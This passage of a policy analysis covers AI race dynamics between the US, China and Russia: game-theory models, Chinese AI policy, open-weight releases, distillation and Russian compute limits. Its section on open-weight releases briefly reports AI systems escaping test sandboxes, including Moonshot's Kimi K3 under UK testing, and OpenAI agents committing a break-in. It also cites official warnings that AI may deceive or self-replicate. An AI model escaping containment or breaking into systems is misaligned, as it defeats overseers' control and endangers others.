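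Regime type could affect how a government estimates risk. Officials in a dictatorship may hide accidents from their superiors, while an elected government may hear about the risk mainly from companies with products to sell. Governments may also differ in how much they mind a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) assumes that autocracies mind less, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In its model, a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than against another democracy. It is a guess that this care over casualties extends to AI, and any government that minded disaster less, democratic or autocratic, would have the same effect on its rival. In the worked example, a government that thinks a catastrophe is no worse than a rival's lead has a threshold of 0.47 instead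 of 0.43. A disagreement about the probability of catastrophe can easily matter more than this difference in how much governments mind one.

Governments may also differ in how much they value a rival's lead. Leaders who think a foreign lead would end their rule may value it at 0. With the high estimate, they would need to be 93% sure of the rival's restraint, compared with 87% if they valued its lead at 0.4. With the low estimate, however, a government that values a rival's lead at 0.4 would value a race at 0.60, more than shared restraint, and so would have no reason to want an agreement.

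Neither a dictatorship nor a democracy is obviously the more reliable partner in an agreement. A dictatorship can more easily keep a secret programme out of the press and the courts, but voters in a democracy can replace a government that signed an agreement with one that rejects it.

### The security dilemma

Distrust can also grow out of measures a state takes to protect itself. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites the political scientist Robert Jervis on this security dilemma. It is most acute when rivals cannot tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI fits this description well, since a model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair them or exploit them to attack others.

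Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers, so both could expect to win.

In a stag hunt, a large new data centre can end restraint even if its owner built it only as insurance, because the rival may no longer be confident enough that the owner will hold back. Reassurance can help, for instance if inspectors confirm what the data centre is doing. Reassurance helps much less in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that prefers to race while its rival holds back will race even if it trusts the rival completely.

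### How careful the racers are

States that race can still choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this choice. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds AI first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

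A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. More enmity always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. When e is 1, µ is 2 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which makes the risk of disaster 60%.

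Knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. For two teams with the same e and µ, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, one in three if each knows only its own, and five in twelve if both know both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is also weak. When both capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts precautions if its rival is close behind.

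The result does not always hold, since public knowledge lowers the risk from 78% to 67% when e and µ are both 0.5. The safest case, in which teams do not know their own capability, is also of little use today. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the state of AI research in 2013, but governments can now read estimates of how many months China is behind.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck by adding a parameter, m, that sets how decisive a lead is. If one state's score is higher by d, it wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−md)). A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of races when m is 1 and 65% when m is 6. When m is very high, even a tiny lead almost always wins.

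The finding about information therefore depends on how decisive the race is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. In a less decisive race, a state gains little by cutting precautions, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. Public knowledge then does more good than harm, because a state that knows it is far behind has less reason to take risks.

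Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957, Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress on long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Better information might have prevented that rush. But information can also start a race. The launch of Sputnik showed Washington that a close rival had just overtaken it, and this set off the space race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't test the model.

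The atomic bomb is their example of a race that became more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they spent heavily to finish it. AI may follow the same course if developers become confident that a specific amount of compute will produce a decisive system. Roussel and colleagues likewise think that certainty about what superintelligence requires might encourage a confident leader to race.

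Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states take fewer precautions when the loser's work can cause a disaster too, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care. The assumption is realistic for AI, since the company in second place also trains and runs powerful models.

In both models everyone races, and the only choice is how carefully. Fudenberg and Koh instead model firms that can slow down together, and secrecy harms these firms. If they can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before release, a slower pace becomes harder to sustain, presumably because nobody can respond to progress they cannot see. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information may play a different role where agreements are possible. The case for transparency is therefore much stronger between states that are trying to slow down than between close rivals that will race anyway.

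Real people may take more risks than such models predict. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a formal model of competition between states, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. The players bore the risk of their own choices, however, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm countries that had been careful. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the temptation to catch up than of how leaders would treat a danger to everyone.

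### If somebody will build it anyway

Abraham and colleagues assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, so restraint means developing it at a normal pace rather than not developing it. The first country to build it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x.

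A country that accelerates alone therefore raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x and gains an expected (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, both countries can settle on the normal pace, but each will still accelerate if it expects the other to.

For example, if A is 1, B is 0.1 and x is 0.2, a country gains 0.27 by accelerating. If B falls to 0, the gain rises to 0.30. Fear of losing encourages racing here because somebody still wins under careful development. It did not move the threshold in the earlier example, where nobody took the lead under shared restraint. Which model fits better depends on whether governments expect a pause to last. If they see it as a short delay before one of them wins, they have more reason to use the time to get ahead.

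Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once, and this threat can preserve restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when restraint yields higher payoffs than a race until AGI arrives.

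Suppose that A, B and x are again 1, 0.1 and 0.2, and that c is 0.07. In each round without AGI, shared restraint yields 0.02 more than mutual racing, while accelerating alone yields 0.05 more. The threat works if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but fails if the chance is 50%. This is a problem for diplomacy because governments may not take the danger seriously until AGI looks close, when the threat has lost most of its deterrent effect.

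*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends RAND's work to risks that accumulate over time and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. But mutual racing can remain an equilibrium even where an agreement is possible, as in the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026).

### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these models. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which is close to the low estimate in the worked example. The worked example gives a prisoner's dilemma at that risk, but Roussel and colleagues conclude that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. Such models can show which beliefs would justify a race, but not whether those beliefs are correct or whether the leaders in Washington and Beijing hold them.

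Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same payoffs and beliefs, which they acknowledge is a limitation. China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced system first, in which case it would have less to gain from winning. A country that can quickly copy the winner also has less to lose by coming second.

A state's policy also reflects competing interests within it. The United States has declared a race with China while repeatedly loosening its controls on advanced chips. This would be a strange strategy for a single player, but it is easy to understand as a compromise between officials and companies who want different things. A change of government can also alter the payoffs, although most of the models hold them fixed.

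Companies are also racing one another. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, but governments that sign an agreement could still have trouble enforcing it at home. In the worked example, if competition between companies under a loosely enforced agreement raised the risk under restraint from 0.05 to 0.20, the threshold would rise from 0.43 to 0.52. A government that cannot restrain its own companies therefore has less reason to keep an agreement with a rival.

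## What China says and does about advanced AI

The statements and actions of China's government and companies only partly support what American advocates of racing usually assume, that China wants to build superintelligence first. China's aims matter because a government that mainly fears falling behind might accept a pause if its rival stopped too, while one determined to be first would be a poor partner.

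A state racing to superintelligence would probably run a national programme or put its leading companies under one command. It would gather its scarce chips in a few places and keep its best work secret. Its leaders would name superintelligence, or something close to it, as a goal and drop safety rules that slowed the work. These signs can mislead, since American companies race one another without a state programme, and a well-hidden programme would leave few public traces.

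### Plans, money and compute

The 2017 national plan's goal of world leadership in AI was broad enough to include industrial robots as well as frontier models. Some observers interpreted Chinese policy as a race to AGI early on. South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, published when most experts thought superintelligence was decades away, described China as strongly committed to a race to AGI. But it also reported that Chinese AI had attracted only $2.6 billion in four and a half years, a seventh of the American total.

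The main current policy is "AI Plus", which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025. According to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), the government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. What those percentages measure is not entirely clear, as Minval Politika notes in a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article. According to the same summary, the policy aims to raise industrial productivity, ease demographic problems, increase innovation and spread Chinese technical standards abroad.

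China could pursue all of these aims without superintelligence. Spreading AI through the economy takes compute, and chips running AI for factories cannot train a larger model at the same time. A government that was short of chips and wanted superintelligence above all would have reason to ration such uses, but Chinese officials are promoting them. China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports that officials at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 promised to integrate AI more deeply with industry.

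China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025 and included more than 6,200 companies, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC (2026). This total covers far more than frontier models, so it does not show that China is investing heavily in AGI.

China hasn't pooled its compute either. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and because it is spread over so many developers, each has much less to train with than a single national project would. The companies are also small. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. China's AI industry doesn't look like a Manhattan Project, though competition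 among dozens of companies could still produce rapid progress.

Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and Chinese companies publish most of their best models. Publishing them is good evidence against a secret state project built around those models. It is weaker evidence of what the companies want, because companies that are behind give away little by publishing models that can only do what the leader's models already do.

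### What leaders and companies say they want

Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026 with an unusually prominent speech on AI. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) describes AI as a new engine of economic growth, encourages open source and offers developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars. Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to ensure that AI is "always under human control", and for constant improvement of measures against loss of control. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence, but this is only weak evidence that China is not racing to build them, because a leader who was secretly racing would be unlikely to tell foreign guests.

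What officials tell people at home is better evidence. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in an official magazine that AI was the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story, quotes Chen and reports that officials were alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic system that finds security flaws automatically, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August, Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, said it had done so.

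This is the clearest known case of the Chinese government pressing for a specific frontier capability, though it does not necessarily show a wish to dominate. Chen warned that Mythos and a similar OpenAI model could threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A system that finds security flaws would help China repair its own networks, but it would also help China attack other countries' networks, so Washington has reason to worry whether the main motive was defense or attack.

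Several companies state much larger ambitions than the government does. AI Snack Bytes' *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)* quotes Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, as calling AGI a near certainty and only a starting point toward superintelligence. According to Vedomosti, Chen Deli of DeepSeek told a conference in November 2025 that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years. He measured the AI revolution's success by whether it replaced most jobs, but also wanted AI companies to warn the public which occupations would go first.

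In July 2026, Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend two years on a "Touch High Project" to build AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions, Mint reports. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and many consider it the most likely route to a sudden loss of control. Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea", according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post's writer has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may see self-improvement as ordinary engineering.

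These statements are partly advertising. Alibaba sells the cloud computing that customers would use to run such systems, and Z.AI has reason to impress its shareholders. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also points out that the state puts pressure on Chinese companies but doesn't make all their decisions, so the statements don't show what the government wants.

### Safety rules and official warnings

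China has been adding to its AI safety guidance. In September 2024, a framework issued under the guidance of the country's internet regulator warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle, Reuters reports. In the 2026 edition, published in September, the regulator wrote that AI was becoming more capable of deception. A senior foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

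These frameworks set out principles and are not legally binding on developers. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* collects five analysts' assessments of Xi's speech. One of them, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, says Chinese regulators focus on applications and place only modest requirements on the general-purpose models underneath. That left China few frontier safety rules to drop, so whether it dropped any is a weak test of whether it is racing. New rules would be more informative. Another of the analysts, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, expects more testing before release and tighter limits on what companies may publish.

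Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in the same forum that Chinese officials may use "control" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She found Xi's speech notable because it contained his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, but doubts that it shows concern about AI pursuing its own aims.

Chen's essay partly supports her. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six principal risks, including a threat to the political regime. His first concern, according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, was that hostile forces would use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen did not mention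 human extinction.

Two months later, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* went much further, publishing a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

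Chinese scientists had raised the danger earlier. At an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, signed a joint statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In February 2026, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in a China Daily interview, *Superintelligence development* (2026), that safety should come before speed in work on superintelligence. The newspaper noted that the views were not necessarily its own. State media thus allow experts to question superintelligence, but companies such as Z.AI have not followed their advice.

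Lu thinks Chinese officials have become more concerned because Chinese models are approaching the frontier. When the models lagged further behind, in Lu's account, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, similarly told the Wall Street Journal that engineers in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. If both are right, a country that is behind will tend to judge the risk lower than the leader does, which makes an early agreement harder.

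### Diffusion, or a race with too few chips

Analysts disagree about how to interpret this record. One group believes that China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy and stop depending on foreign suppliers. The editor's introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the scholar Di Dongsheng, contrasts America's pursuit of superintelligence with the Chinese leadership's apparent preference so far for practical uses. Di expects America's "AI bubble" to burst. A government that shared his view would see little reason to copy an expensive gamble and might prefer to wait.

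Others think Chinese developers are racing as fast as their chips allow. Helen Toner, a researcher at the Georgetown research centre CSET, contributed to the NBC News article *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). In a note on the article, CSET says Alibaba's embrace of AGI and superintelligence challenges the belief that China cares only about applications. The best reporting on this side comes from the Wall Street Journal, which found that government offices and laboratories were concentrating on catching up, and that some engineers considered an existential threat too distant to justify slowing down.

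The shortage of chips makes these two readings hard to tell apart. Chinese companies may build smaller, cheaper models because they prefer them or because they cannot train larger ones, and a real test would require giving them all the compute they wanted. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their choices to both industry constraints and government policy. Qian writes that the shortage also makes it harder to recruit researchers from American laboratories, which pay roughly eight times as much, because researchers with little compute are less free to try new ideas. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but the extra power cannot make up for missing chips.

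Evidence from the second half of 2026 has strengthened the case that companies are racing. Z.AI's plan for self-improving AI goes well beyond the practical applications that AI Plus promotes, and the campaign to match Mythos shows that the government will push companies toward the frontier when it feels threatened. Official warnings about loss of control also became more explicit during those months. The government seems to want widespread adoption and rough equality with the United States, while several companies would apparently build AGI if they could. There is still no good public evidence of a state project to reach superintelligence first.

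That conclusion does not settle whether China would slow down. In September, its foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", but it was responding to Dario Amodei, who had called for one while also supporting chip controls that would widen the American lead. The ministry's spokesman complained of "threat narratives" and "malicious competition", according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. Almost any government in China's position would reject a slowdown designed to keep it behind. It is not known how China would respond to a limit that applied equally to both countries. On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs found that China's short record of the meeting added little detail.

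### How a follower uses the leader's work

A country can stay near the frontier without discovering everything for itself. When a laboratory publishes a method, a follower can skip many of the experiments that failed. An open-weight model helps even more, because the follower can take the finished parameters and train them further for its own purposes. People who return from abroad also bring knowledge with them. Moonshot AI's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned from the United States, although Qian cites research showing that such returns are uncommon. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

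Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, works even when the leading developer publishes nothing. The follower sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The follower needs a reasonably good model to begin with and enough chips to train it, and it copies the abilities that the answers reveal, not the stronger model's parameters. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute concerns developers who distil a competitor's model without permission, perhaps through many accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

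On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models. They called the activity aggressive, malicious and targeted, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). OpenAI had told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. The agencies and OpenAI have an interest in presenting Chinese progress as derived from American work, and neither accusation shows how much of that progress distillation explains.

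Distillation has probably become more valuable as developers have shifted compute from pre-training, in which a model learns from raw text, to post-training, which sharpens particular skills. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training rose from about 5% to 55%. Post-training requires specialised data that Chinese companies still often have to buy, and they could possibly use a stronger model's answers instead.

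Theft could give a follower the leader's model parameters or the designs of its computers. In the best-known criminal case, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in March 2024 with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with firms in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files concerned the infrastructure for training models rather than a finished model.

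All these channels make the follower's speed depend partly on the leader's. They also give Americans who favour a slowdown a reason to ask first for stricter export controls and measures against distillation, so that the United States would have a larger lead when it slows down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. If no lead ever feels large enough, this strategy postpones the slowdown indefinitely.

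### Why open-weight releases complicate an agreement

China's open-weight models have spread too widely for anyone to recall them. Alibaba's Qwen family had been downloaded 700 million times on Hugging Face by January 2026, and other developers had built about 200,000 models from it, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Aposta em aplicações práticas leva China à dianteira da corrida global* (2026). Once a company publishes a model's parameters, the company's government cannot switch off the copies or force users to install a safety update. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further.

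If the United States and China agreed to stop training more capable systems, countries and groups outside the agreement would therefore still have every published model. They could keep improving those models with less compute than it took to create them. Inspectors monitoring large data centres might miss some of this work because it can be done on smaller, scattered machines. If a developer published a dangerous model just before a pause began, the pause would come too late to contain it.

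Reuters reports that in August 2026, Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a sandbox, a closed environment in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. American models have also broken out of test environments, but their owners can restrict access to them or withdraw them. Moonshot AI cannot do that with copies of Kimi K3 that other people have already downloaded.

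Openness also helps with safety and verification. Hugging Face used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI agents in July 2026, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Foreign experts can examine a published Chinese model without Beijing's permission, so they can reliably assess at least the models that China chooses to release. An agreement that pushed China to keep its models closed would reduce the spread of dangerous capabilities but make China's progress harder to follow.

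Limits on open release would also hurt China more than the United States, whose leading models are mostly closed. The Chinese government called AI an "international public good" in *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published through Xinhua, and Xi endorsed open source again in 2026. Schaefer, writing in DigiChina, sees open source as an opportunity to make other countries depend on Chinese technology while cheap American alternatives are scarce. But she also reports speculation that Chinese companies will have to close their models, because training is expensive and the risks of release grow with capability. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese models. A ban on publishing models above a set level of capability might therefore suit China's interests better in a few years than it would now.

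### What Beijing wants in return

China's clearest complaint is about chips. In his July speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others, which the Wall Street Journal interpreted as a veiled attack on American export controls. Chen likewise warned that leading countries might use national security to justify technology controls, dominate industry standards and build closed systems. Xi did not offer to limit Chinese AI in exchange for chips, but Chinese negotiators would probably ask for access to them because that concession would matter most to developers whose progress depends on compute.

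Offering China chips in exchange for restraint on AI is risky because the chips would also help China race if the agreement failed. The United States could reduce this risk by releasing the chips in stages, or by supplying computing power from data centres that inspectors can visit. In December 2025 it decided to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China without obtaining any limit on Chinese AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends looser controls, arguing that they do little harm unless a breakthrough to superintelligence is close.

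A licence does not guarantee sales, however. Nvidia stated in its annual report that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year, according to the Greek site Infocom. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei displayed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links many of its own chips to train large models. China will concede less to obtain American systems as it becomes able to build more of its own.

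Beijing would also want assurance that chip access would last. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance argues that the last three American administrations, despite their differences, have all seen China as the most important strategic competitor in AI. If the Chinese government agrees, it will expect that the next president could cut off access again, and it will hesitate to give up anything it could not quickly rebuild.

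## What Russia can do alone, and whether it could spoil an agreement

An agreement between Washington and Beijing on the terms of chip access would not bind Russia. People who worry about Russia often cite President Vladimir Putin's prediction, made to students on 1 September 2017, that the leader in AI would rule the world (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). In a less well-known part of the same remark, he said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how (AP, 2017, *Putin*).

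On 26 November 2026, at Sberbank's annual AI Journey conference in Moscow, Putin recalled the prediction and revised it. He said that the situation had "changed dramatically" and that even the latest generation of AI "no longer guarantees technological superiority". Pravda.ru (2026) reports that he also told the audience that a leading country has to reorganise its management, production and economy around AI.

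Putin may have changed his mind about where the advantage in AI lies. Russian policy had already shifted toward applying AI rather than leading its development. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Russia's national AI strategy, as updated in February 2024, names the United States and China as the leaders and does not claim to compete with them at the frontier. The strategy concentrates on applying algorithms and models from abroad. China, which has far more compute than Russia, also stresses adoption, so a country need not be hopelessly behind to hold this view.

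Or Putin may be presenting Russia's weakness as a virtue. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that in the same speech he complained that the most advanced models cost more and more, that they need "huge new investments" and that banks lending to such projects run a risk. These are reasons to stay out of a contest that Russia cannot afford, but they don't show that the winner would gain little. TASS's *Russia has global advantages in AI development sphere* records that a week earlier, in Shenzhen, he had claimed "global advantages" for Russia in AI and linked them to its nuclear technology, hydrocarbons and hydropower. He seems to choose whichever measure makes Russia look strong.

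The second reading explains more of what he said. The difference matters for an agreement because Russia would have no reason to race, even with plenty of chips, if Putin really thinks that frontier models bring little power. If he is playing them down because Russia can't build them, cheap chips or a stolen model could revive its ambition to compete.

### The programme

Russia's current AI strategy dates from 2019 and runs to 2030. Putin proposed extending it to 2036 and adding a national action plan, according to TASS. *Putin busca renovar estrategia rusa de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he asked a presidential commission on AI to update the strategy.

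Putin created this commission by decree on 26 February 2026. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin, the deputy head of Putin's staff, co-chair it, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Its members include Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, Herman Gref of Sberbank, and Alexander Bortnikov, who heads the FSB security service. The commission is supposed to promote Russian foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks), secure the computing, electronics and electricity they need, and analyse the risks of AI. CSIS infers from the membership that security agencies and favoured companies will shape large AI projects together.

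Putin wants the models to be "sovereign", meaning that Russia builds and controls them. His first reason, given at the conference, was that Russia must not again find itself in a position where "someone presses a button and everything stops working", evidently a reference to the Western suppliers who left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. His second was that a model trained on foreign values would pass them on to millions of users. Both aims call for a Russian model that is good enough, which is much easier to build than the best model in the world. Russian developers can even meet the first aim with foreign open-weight models, because nobody abroad can switch them off.

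In the same speech, Putin said that Russia should not try to block technologies, since this was "simply impossible to do". He was discussing rules inside Russia, where employees already use foreign chatbots without permission, not rejecting a treaty. He also asked for a list of actions that AI agents may not take without human supervision. But according to Sputnik, he insisted that Russia itself set the safety requirements for its foundation models, which would be hard to reconcile with common standards or foreign inspectors.

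### Chips, money and people

The current strategy sets goals for 2030, which CSIS lists with their starting points.

| | Starting point | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 0.073 exaflop | 1 exaflop |
| Corporate investment in AI per year | 123 billion roubles (about $1.5 billion) | 850 billion roubles (about $11 billion) |
| AI specialists graduating per year | 3,048 | 15,500 |

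An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Depending on numerical precision, that is equivalent to between 1,000 and 30,000 H100s. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2% of the world's existing AI compute.

Sanctions are the most immediate obstacle. After the invasion, the United States and the European Union restricted sales of semiconductors and advanced computing equipment to Russia. Nvidia and TSMC stopped supplying the country almost at once, according to RFE/RL (2025), a broadcaster funded by the US government. A person with inside knowledge of Sberbank told RFE/RL that the bank had still acquired about 9,000 graphics processors, the chips usually used for AI, since February 2022. Nobody has confirmed the number, but it fits T1's count of about 18,000 A100-equivalents in the whole country.

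Some chips do reach Russia. The news site T-invariant investigated a supercomputer whose Nvidia hardware came through a Chinese intermediary, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. The purchase documents listed the parts under an invented brand, "SOLAR PEAK". The machine was worth at least $37.4 million, which would buy perhaps a thousand leading chips. CSIS also found that American companies had made about 57% of the AI-relevant processors in captured or downed Russian drones. However, those small commercial parts are much easier to hide in ordinary trade than the tens of thousands of data-centre chips in a large training cluster.

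Russian factories will not fill the gap soon. The most advanced process Russia is aiming for, according to Tom's Hardware, is 65 nanometres, which TSMC reached about two decades ago. Sberbank paid 27 billion roubles for 41.9% of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer, but Element makes parts for weapons and industry, not AI accelerators.

Capital is scarce too. The central bank's key interest rate was 15% in early 2026 even after a cut, according to a Sberbank digest, so borrowing to build a data centre was expensive. Raising money from shareholders is also harder than elsewhere. Kiselev (2026) notes in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that the Russian stock market was worth 45% of GDP in 2020, compared with 80% in China and 195% in the United States.

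Still, money may be less of a constraint than sanctions. If companies met the investment goal for 2030 and spent all $11 billion on chips at $30,000 each, they could buy about 370,000 in a year, or 2% of today's world stock. In practice, much of the money would go to staff, software and buildings. But if Russia could buy chips freely, it could afford many times the compute it has now.

The loss of people is harder to measure. Kiselev writes that "huge numbers" of specialists have emigrated, and CSIS describes the same outflow, but neither gives a figure. One example is Arkady Volozh, the founder of Yandex, who set up Nebius in the Netherlands. In 2025 the company signed a multi-billion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with AI compute. Russia's plan to graduate five times as many specialists may make up for the number who left, but few new graduates will have trained a large model.

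Kiselev thinks the deeper causes are weak property rights and the concentration of power in a small circle, which he believes inevitably leads to technological stagnation. China doesn't fit this theory well, because power there is also highly concentrated, yet its models are only months behind. The war and the sanctions explain more of the difference between Russia and China.

### Five routes to a frontier system

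Russia seems unable to train a frontier model with its own resources. The world's stock of AI compute has been growing 3.3 times a year, so Russia would need 36 times its present stock in three years just to keep its 0.04% share. Its goal is an increase of about 14 times by 2030. A cap on the leaders would slow global growth and make it easier for Russia to catch up, but China alone has well over 200 times as much compute as Russia. As long as Russia cannot buy chips freely, no agreement is needed to prevent it from training a frontier model on its own.

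Chinese chips could help Russia somewhat. Tom's Hardware reports that Sberbank wants Huawei's chips for GigaChat, and United24 Media reports that VTB, another large Russian bank, began deploying Chinese-made processors in March 2026. But Huawei's new training chip, the 950DT, was not due to ship until the last quarter of 2026, and every chip sent to Russia leaves one fewer for Chinese developers, who already have too few. An agreement could close most of this route. If Beijing accepted a limit on its own companies, it would have good reason to forbid exports that let a neighbour exceed that limit, and it would have only a few manufacturers to watch. The intermediaries who resell Nvidia hardware would be harder to stop.

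Russian developers already adapt open-weight models, and CSIS lists Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek among them. Oreshkin says that Russian models may be six to 12 months behind, according to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*. Gref gave a similar figure, but Oreshkin, as co-chair of the commission, is no more neutral than Gref.

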